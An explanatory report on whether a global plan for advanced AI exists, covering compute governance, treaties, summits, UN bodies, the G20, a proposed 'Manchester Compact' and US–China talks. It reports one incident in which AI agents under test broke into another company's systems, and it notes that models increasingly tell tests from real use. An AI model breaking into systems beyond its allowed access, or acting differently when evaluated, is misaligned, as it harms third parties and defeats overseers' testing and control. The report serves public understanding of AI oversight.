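# Is there a global plan for advanced AI, and who controls its development?

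## What would count as a global plan, and what counts as control?

The global governance of advanced AI covers the treaties, laws, company policies and commercial ties that shape how the most capable AI systems are built and who gets to use them. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build those systems. Governments have signed international agreements on AI and companies have published safety promises, so plans exist in a loose sense. Whether they add up to one plan, and whether anybody could stop or redirect the work, depends on how strictly one defines "plan" and "control".

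### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, rather than one specialised job. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains it. Which models count as frontier therefore changes over time, but legislators need a fixed threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers any broad "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

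A plan that left out either the United States or China would leave out a large part of the field. The American frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu are among the strongest in China. On Arena, a website where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google held the top three places in the week of November 16–22, 2026. Meta came fourth and Anthropic seventh, while the highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the rankings. The models are closer than those ranks suggest, because Kimi K3's Elo score of 1488 against the leader's 1527 means that voters would prefer the leader only about 56% of the time. Votes measure taste more than ability, though, so the gap on hard technical work may well be wider. The Next Web (2026) reported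 that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China produced 30, twice as many as it had the year before.

### Where someone could step in

An outsider who wanted to influence a frontier model could do so through its chips, its training, its testing, its release or its use.

The chips and data centers that train and run AI models, known as compute, are physical and hard to hide in bulk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls chips a convenient point for governance because advanced training needs many of them, large numbers are detectable, inspectors can count them, and the supply chain is concentrated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists measures a government might use, including caps on computing power built into the hardware, a global chip register and identity checks on buyers.

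A training run uses chips and data to produce a model. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model, often by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. An authority could forbid a run, cap its size or require particular safety methods. Assessors can also test the model for dangerous abilities and advise against releasing it, but the same report warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

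A company can use an AI model internally, sell access to it over the internet, or publish its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. A rule that applies only at public release misses a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Nobody can recall published weights, but if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can still change it, switch it off, or monitor how customers use it.

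Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments would do far better to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards. He estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the usual AI chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the trained model. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and a state might have no way to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

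That argument holds only while training a model takes far more compute than using it, and Barnett grants that future methods might narrow that gap. Better algorithms are already reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and the estimates Barnett cites for the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. A training run that needs 100,000 GPUs today would need about 11,000 in two years at the low end of that range and about 28 at the high end. With a range that wide, nobody can say with much confidence how long control through chips would last.

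### Five requirements for a plan

A coordinated plan is an agreement that meets five requirements:

1. The parties share a goal, and state it precisely enough to tell whether they have reached it.
2. Each party has tasks to carry out.
3. The parties can check one another's conduct by means other than trust, which is what verification means.
4. Breaking the agreement costs the offender something.
5. The agreement can outlast the leaders who made it.

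*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examined past security agreements with similar questions about what each was for, how its members governed it and whether any nation was suspected of cheating. Verifying an AI agreement would take much more than a sincere promise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can be confident nobody is developing dangerous AI in secret if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and can verify that those chips are being used for something else.

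A treaty can be durable even if states may leave it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit terms of arms, climate and ozone treaties and found that they mainly cover states that want to leave before the goal has been met. Most treaties let them leave after a period of notice. So the practical test of durability is whether a new government that is free to withdraw would still find it worthwhile to stay.

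Most agreements between states or companies fall short of a full plan, some by much more than others, so it helps to rank them by how close they come.

| Rung | What the parties do | Requirements it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Use the same definitions and measurements | None alone, though the others depend on it |
| Principles | Endorse the same broad aims | A shared goal, usually a vague one |
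| Voluntary commitments | Make public promises that no court or regulator can enforce | Goal and tasks, sometimes with outside checks |
| Binding rules | Accept duties whose breach has legal consequences | All five, if the text provides for them |
| Joint programme | Pool money, staff or facilities under common management | All five, and partners who work side by side can check one another more easily |

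Scholars have proposed existing institutions as models for several of these rungs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys their suggestions. These include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science; the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; and CERN, the European physics laboratory, which is a full joint programme. For the top rung, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed an international consortium for advanced AI that would grow out of national moratoria. Others expect a patchwork of overlapping bodies, which could still count as a plan if the bodies together met the five requirements.

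A binding agreement does not guarantee compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention binds 189 parties, but Finke records that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation of it. A voluntary scheme with good inspectors might achieve more than a binding one without inspectors.

### A plan that worked: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, comes close to meeting all five requirements. It grew out of a more modest agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, which mainly committed states to research and left the actual limits for later.

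The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in its amended text, sets dated limits on the chemicals it aims to eliminate. Each party had to hold its consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays) to the 1986 level, then cut it to 25 percent of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1996. Developing countries with low consumption could delay for ten years. The treaty could take effect before every country had joined, once eleven ratifications covered two-thirds of world consumption.

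Each party reports its production, imports and exports every year, and expert panels review the limits at least every four years. Self-reporting makes cheating easier, but atmospheric measurements provide a second source of evidence. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), continuous ozone monitoring plays a key role in judging whether the treaty works. This check is incomplete. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties were still discussing a gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists observe in the air. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged voluntary data sharing but reached no decision on new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

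The treaty used trade restrictions to put pressure on countries that stayed out. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from those countries, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them, which cut outsiders off from both customers and suppliers in member countries. Outsiders were exempt only if they showed that they followed the treaty's rules. The treaty has a separate procedure for members that don't comply. Richer parties also finance a Multilateral Fund that covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. In November 2026 they settled on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new.

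The treaty now has 198 parties. Any party may leave on a year's notice after being bound for four years, but none has. The Paris Agreement on climate change has an exit clause with nearly the same structure, and the United States has used it twice, as Finke notes, so the clause cannot be why parties stay. A likelier explanation is what they would lose by leaving. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. In 2016, in Kigali, the parties extended the plan by agreeing to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and warm the climate without depleting ozone. By October 2026, 175 parties had ratified that amendment, and almost all had met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

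AI development moves faster than the chemical industry did, involves more kinds of actors, and gives its leaders a more immediate competitive advantage. It also has no obvious substitute that offers the same benefits without the risks. Copying a model leaves no trace that every country can measure, unlike releasing CFCs into the shared atmosphere.

### Who can start, stop or redirect the work

Effective control is the practical ability to start, stop or redirect AI development, whether or not the law grants it. To help identify who has it, we can ask who can start a training run, who can stop one, and who can change its direction, for instance by insisting on a different safety method or purpose. Later sections apply these questions, along with the five requirements, to governments, companies and their suppliers.

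In this field, "control" also commonly refers to human control over AI systems themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Effective control concerns power among people and institutions, though none of them would have effective control over a system that escaped.

Different actors often hold the legal authority over AI development and the practical ability to control it. A regulator may have the right to halt a training run but no means of detecting it, while a chip supplier with no legal say over a model may be able to withhold the hardware. Legal authority can also be partial. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law's disclosure requirements for frontier developers, which include written safety frameworks and incident reports.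 The state learns more about a training run through these disclosures but can't use them to decide whether the run begins. Barnett's practical test is whether governments as a group would still have the capacity to restrain further frontier development if they came to see it as unacceptably dangerous.

An actor with only a veto can stop AI development but can't choose what happens instead. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same monitoring as halting it, since in each case a state has to know what training happens within its borders. That seems right about monitoring, but steering also requires someone to decide how the model should differ and get engineers to build it that way, neither of which is needed to cut the power to a data center.

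Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries and the other parties each have the power to block a tighter limit, but neither group can impose one on the other. When the parties cannot reach consensus, tightening a limit requires two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.

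## What have governments agreed together?

Since 2023 governments have issued several summit declarations, opened one treaty for signature, set up two UN bodies and endorsed a G20 statement on technology policy. Only the treaty creates legal duties, and China took no part in negotiating it. No AI agreement lets countries vote on one another's conduct the way members of the Montreal Protocol can.

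### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. In a speech the UK government published as *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Britain's technology secretary told delegates that the declaration was the first international statement on frontier AI. The signatories committed to understanding the risks of frontier AI better and agreed that someone had to address them. They set no limit on any model and appointed nobody to check what they did afterwards.

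Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* lists two more practical results of the summit. One was a deal to vet companies' models before release, but it depended on the companies' consent and did not include China. The other was an expert panel like the UN's climate panel. The new panel's work became the *International AI Safety Report*.

Governments came closer to a testable goal at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a longer statement. The ministers agreed to work out the threshold at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. States could then have checked whether a given model had crossed that threshold. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement, and the signatories had no way to check on one another.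 Sixteen companies also made safety pledges at the summit.

Ministers had meant to bring proposals for those thresholds to the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contained none. It dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain declined. Stan (2026) recalls in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against paralysing the technology with regulation. British officials, by contrast, said the text had too little practical detail on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

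The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, endorsing a declaration along with China and more than 80 other governments and organisations. The declaration was mostly about access to AI, skills and economic growth, and its schemes for sharing tools and resources were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it did not commit the country to anything it had not already chosen to do.

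### One treaty and one code of conduct

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed. The treaty binds signatories only once they ratify it.

A country that ratifies the treaty must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It can apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or take other measures to the same end. National defence is outside the treaty, and parties may exempt their national security work. Research on systems that are not yet in use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights. This exemption would probably cover the training of an unreleased frontier model,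 which is what people worried about frontier AI most want to govern.

Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of all the parties, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The treaty doesn't provide for visits by foreign inspectors or set a penalty for a breach. A party can leave on about three months' notice, compared with a year for the Montreal Protocol.

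The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, addressed AI developers more directly. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it began the Hiroshima AI Process and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. Under the code, they should test their models before and after release, publish what the models can and can't do, share information about incidents and protect the model weights from theft. Since 2025, the OECD, an economic organisation made up mostly of rich countries, has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire about the code. Outsiders can therefore compare the answers, though nobody audits them and companies don't have to submit any.

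Governments have kept the process going without giving it much political weight. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but that G7 leaders left the process out of the texts from their June meeting in Évian, France. They had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. The leaders were most specific about children, calling for age-appropriate chatbots and joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

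### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members and assesses evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and other groups. They meet to exchange good practice, share national experience and build common approaches, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Neither body can write rules or inspect anyone.

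The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists findings in seven areas, from AI science to human rights and child safety. Tanner and colleagues highlight two findings relevant to a global plan. The first is that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the hardware. The second is that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged. The panel also said governments face a dilemma because they need evidence before they act, but clear evidence may come too late.

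The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies, because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political pressure to be believed. Avoiding recommendations protects the panel's credibility, but it leaves governments with findings and no proposals for what to do.

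In September the panel showed that it could respond to events. On September 21, as world leaders gathered in New York, it published an assessment of an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions researchers had long warned about had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it. The experts concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents. They also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance, but no state had a duty to respond.

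The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, with more than 60 ministers among them, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

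- AI holds promise for development, provided countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children's safety above all, need protection throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

It is hard to see how a government could be caught breaking any of these. The written consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 submissions and showed a sharper disagreement. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests why, since advanced chips and AI capabilities are mostly in the United States and China. A government with little AI of its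 own has more reason to ask for a share of the technology than for limits on it.

The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024 but later opposed the new panel. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States still sent an adviser from the White House science office to Geneva, where the adviser spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

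China supports the UN bodies and is also setting up one of its own. In Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier had proposed a year earlier. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African countries had joined, and some thought the exercise was more about appearances than clear commitments. In June, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and mineral supply chains. Several of the experts feared that the two groups would deepen a division into camps.

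The panel's mandate lasts three years, but the Dialogue's covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly renews it, the only forum on AI governance where every country has a seat will close after its second session.

### The G20 and APEC in late 2026

The G20 brings together the largest economies, including the United States and China, and the United States held its presidency in 2026. Before technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on September 1, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan points out that this request was about procedure, because the Americans were trying to keep other countries from setting up any bodies that could write rules. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

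The G20 ministers issued their statement the next day. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said all 20 countries had agreed to it, as IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports. In it, the ministers call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions. They want AI in public services, workers with better technical skills and more resilient supply chains. They affirm that consumers will decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs. They describe the partnerships, cooperation and knowledge sharing as "voluntary".

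The ministers also adopted the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which advise governments to rely first on the rules they already have for each sector and to write new ones only to fill gaps. The principles also advise regulators to weigh what a country loses by adopting a technology late. Neither text addresses the risk of people losing control of an AI system, and neither asks developers to test frontier models or report incidents.

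The American request did not fully succeed. The ministers did not rule out new institutions, and they kept references to risk-based policy and trustworthy AI. The G20 can't compel anyone, but Stan notes that national governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. A government that wants to resist outside oversight of AI can now quote a sentence about sovereignty that every member has endorsed.

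G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026. The American presidency has built its agenda around cutting regulation, securing energy supplies and promoting new technologies, so the September text is the natural starting point for any statement they make on AI.

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes the United States and China, met under Chinese chairmanship. Its ministers adopted a statement on regional AI cooperation in July. In November, just before leaders gathered in Shenzhen, the Chinese official Chen Xu told reporters that members were focusing on the safe deployment and responsible use of AI and had reached an important consensus. *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026) reports that he gave no details of the consensus. Washington and Beijing can both accept the words "safe" and "responsible",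 at least while they remain undefined. Presidents Trump and Xi have made separate agreements with each other.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it for a global agreement on AI. Burnham announced the aim in September 2026, arguing that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China would make it an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On November 30 the prime minister gave a committee of senior members of Parliament the outline of a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four elements:

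1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third element would go furthest. Burnham told the committee that the experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). None of the summit declarations provides for anything like these "embedded evaluators". However, the experts would be checking companies, and the outline has no equivalent for checking whether a government keeps its word. Burnham also did not explain what would happen if a company in California or Hangzhou turned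 the evaluators away.

Prime Minister Burnham said that the announcement came out of conversations with AI companies, other leaders and Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. He quoted a letter that the institute had sent the day before. Its staff wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. They believed, though with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

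The timetable looks slow beside that warning. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Britain then has until the leaders' summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). The software tasks that AI agents can manage would grow more than threefold in that time, by the UN panel's slower estimate. South Korea is due to hold the presidency after Britain and could drop the subject.

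The largest obstacle is getting American consent. The G20 works by consensus, so any member has a veto, and the Trump administration spent 2026 arguing against the international oversight that the compact would need. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but has called warnings that it threatens human existence a "HOAX". Burnham promised him a "measured approach". Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, also lists China's own ambitions, pressure from technology companies and internal disagreements as difficulties. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could go ahead without the United States, but it would then exclude most of the frontier developers.

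Burnham said companies might be easier to win over than governments, because some people in the industry had said that intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, the member of Parliament asking the questions, was less sure, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Britain also has little domestic law to show as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home.

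### Shared norms or empty declarations?

The table scores the main instruments on the five requirements for a coordinated plan.

| Instrument | Shared goal | Tasks | Verification | Cost of breach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Vague, and different each time | Mostly research and discussion | None | None | Weak |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for human rights | Yes | Self-reports and national oversight bodies | None in the treaty | Moderate: a treaty, but easy to leave |
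| Hiroshima process | Partial | Yes, for companies | Published self-reports | None | Moderate: the OECD runs it |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Vague | Assess evidence and talk | None | None | Panel three years, Dialogue one more session |
| G20 ministers' statement | Growth and adoption | Voluntary | None | None | Weak |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Human control, not yet defined | Mainly for developers | Independent experts, for companies only | None announced | Nothing announced |

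One reason for hope is that the Montreal Protocol also began with a modest agreement to do research. The expert panel that governments agreed on at Bletchley has produced a regular international assessment, and the UN now has a scientific panel with members from every region. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues convened saw the two groups of scientists converging on the same risks, and noted that the categories in the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. That may be the best evidence that shared norms are forming, because China adopted the vocabulary even though it did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement.

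Sceptics can argue that the talks have mostly led to further talks. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and human rights groups, took part in a July 2026 event in Geneva where participants said that international AI governance had created places to exchange views, but had not shown how those views affect decisions or given affected communities real influence. The summit texts also became less demanding as more countries signed. Ministers from 27 countries promised to work on danger thresholds in 2024, and two years later more than 80 governments endorsed a text about access and growth.

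The sceptics have the stronger argument on obligations, and the hopeful reading is right only about shared knowledge. States agreed dated limits on CFCs within two years of the Vienna Convention. More than three years after Bletchley, governments have agreed no limit on any AI model and have stopped working towards the one threshold they promised. The experts in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when a freely downloadable model causes an incident.

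## What do the major powers plan, and what have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The United States, China and the European Union each have plans for AI, mainly to get more of it sooner. Since 2024, American and Chinese leaders have reached understandings to hold talks, to warn each other about AI incidents and, according to the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to limit any model or training run.

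### The American plan

The Trump administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The introduction describes a contest for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. The plan states that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world".

The administration mainly plans to remove obstacles for companies. It wants federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to withhold AI funding from states whose own rules it considers burdensome. It also wants faster permits for data centers, sales of complete packages of American chips and models to allies, and stricter enforcement of export controls. Intelligence agencies are to gather information on foreign frontier projects, and a government testing center is to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The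 plan sets no date for the race to end, and few of its recommendations have deadlines.

The plan also gives the government little say over what frontier developers build. The federal role is to create the conditions for "private-sector-led innovation", and each developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. The administration concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and it recommends a defence research programme on AI control and on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a particular output. Its reason is that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict.

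President Trump added a federal programme in November 2025 when he ordered the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, then use them to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The department wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. It was given 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the system working on one of them. Genesis therefore has the tasks and dates that the Action Plan mostly lacks, but it is a plan for using AI in science and leaves frontier developers to pursue their own plans.

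### China's plans at home and abroad

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its AI Plus policy in August 2025. The policy calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. It directs officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. China could meet all of these adoption targets with models somewhat weaker than the best American ones.

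In its October 2025 recommendations for China's 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies that foreign governments could withhold. A 2017 strategy is more openly competitive, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

China presented its international plan, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in Shanghai in July 2025. Its 13 points include shared computing infrastructure, open-source models, common safety standards and help for developing countries, with the UN in a leading role. The plan seems to be more an offer of access to AI than a set of limits on it. At the same event, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Times (2026) reported that China's partners in the organization are mainly from the Global South.

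### Europe's targets

Europe starts from a weaker position because, despite its strong researchers and large market, it has few frontier developers and rents much of its computing from American companies. In its AI Continent Action Plan, from April 2025, the European Commission says it wants to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI and at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Part of the money is for "gigafactories", sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where European companies could train large models.

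The Commission presents this as a matter of sovereignty, meaning that Europe could keep developing and using AI even if a foreign supplier or government cut it off. New data centers only partly provide that, because Europe would still have to buy most of their advanced chips from American designers.

| Plan | Goal | Main means | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | The world's most powerful AI | Deregulation, infrastructure, exports to allies | None |
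| Genesis Mission | Twice as productive research | National laboratories' computers and data | About 2035 |
| AI Plus | AI throughout the economy and society | Adoption targets and state support | 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
| China's five-year plan | Self-reliance in chips and software | State-backed research and industry | 2030 |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Wider access, with the UN in the lead | Shared infrastructure and a new organisation | None |
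| AI Continent Action Plan | More European computing, less dependence | €200 billion and large computing sites | 2030–2032 |

### Where the plans fit together and where they collide

Much of what the three powers plan is compatible. A Chinese factory that adopts AI does not stop an American one from doing the same, and a cure from the Genesis Mission would also work for patients in China. All three powers also want research into making AI reliable, since unreliable AI is hard to sell or use in hospitals.

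The American and Chinese plans conflict over which country will lead in AI. The United States defines success as having the most powerful AI systems, which only one country can have, so China can succeed on those terms only if America fails. China's 2017 goal creates the same conflict. Chinese self-reliance in chips would not reduce America's supply, but it would remove much of Washington's power to slow Chinese developers by withholding hardware. The two governments also compete for the same customers. In its plan, the United States treats freely downloadable models as valuable because they could become global standards, which it wants to rest on "American values", while China offers its own open models and training to developing countries. Europe's plan conflicts more mildly with the American one, in that American companies lose every contract Europe moves to its own suppliers.

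None of the plans sets out what should happen once AI exceeds human ability. The American plan funds research on control but names no level of capability at which developers should slow down or the government should take charge. Chinese and European officials have written more about safety rules, and the EU has a binding AI Act, but their plans for computing and adoption also call only for further growth. A government could meet every target in the table without settling who decides whether to build a superintelligence.

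### From Lima to Washington

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first understanding between American and Chinese leaders on a limit for AI. Meeting in Lima, they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was narrow and easy to make, since neither government had announced any wish to give that decision to a machine, and it gave neither side a way to inspect the other's command system. The two presidents had agreed in 2023 to open government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but they published no joint result and held no second round before Biden left office.

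Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026, when they met three times in seven months. In Beijing in May, they adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". In Liu's reading, Washington was promoting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and said the meeting had given AI a more practical place in the two countries' strategic talks.

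US and Chinese officials then held an AI session in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the talks, US officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

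Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the results. The item covers a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

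ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts together. They match almost word for word but differ on what the dialogue is about. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that name for the technology, while China announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and did not use the American term. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026".

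The dispute over the name matters for any later agreement. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and a treaty about such systems would need a word for them. Once the American government uses the word for every chatbot, a promise about "super intelligence" could refer to existing systems, ones nobody has built, or both.

The governments also disagree about how the dialogue should relate to global governance of AI. The United States accepts the talks only if they don't lead to global rules. The White House's Michael Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China sees the talks as an addition to global rules. Two days after the Chinese list appeared, a journalist in Beijing asked whether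 talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### What the incident channel does

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the preparations, told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that the channel should let either country promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident. He said the two governments were still setting it up. Both statements come from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of the speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

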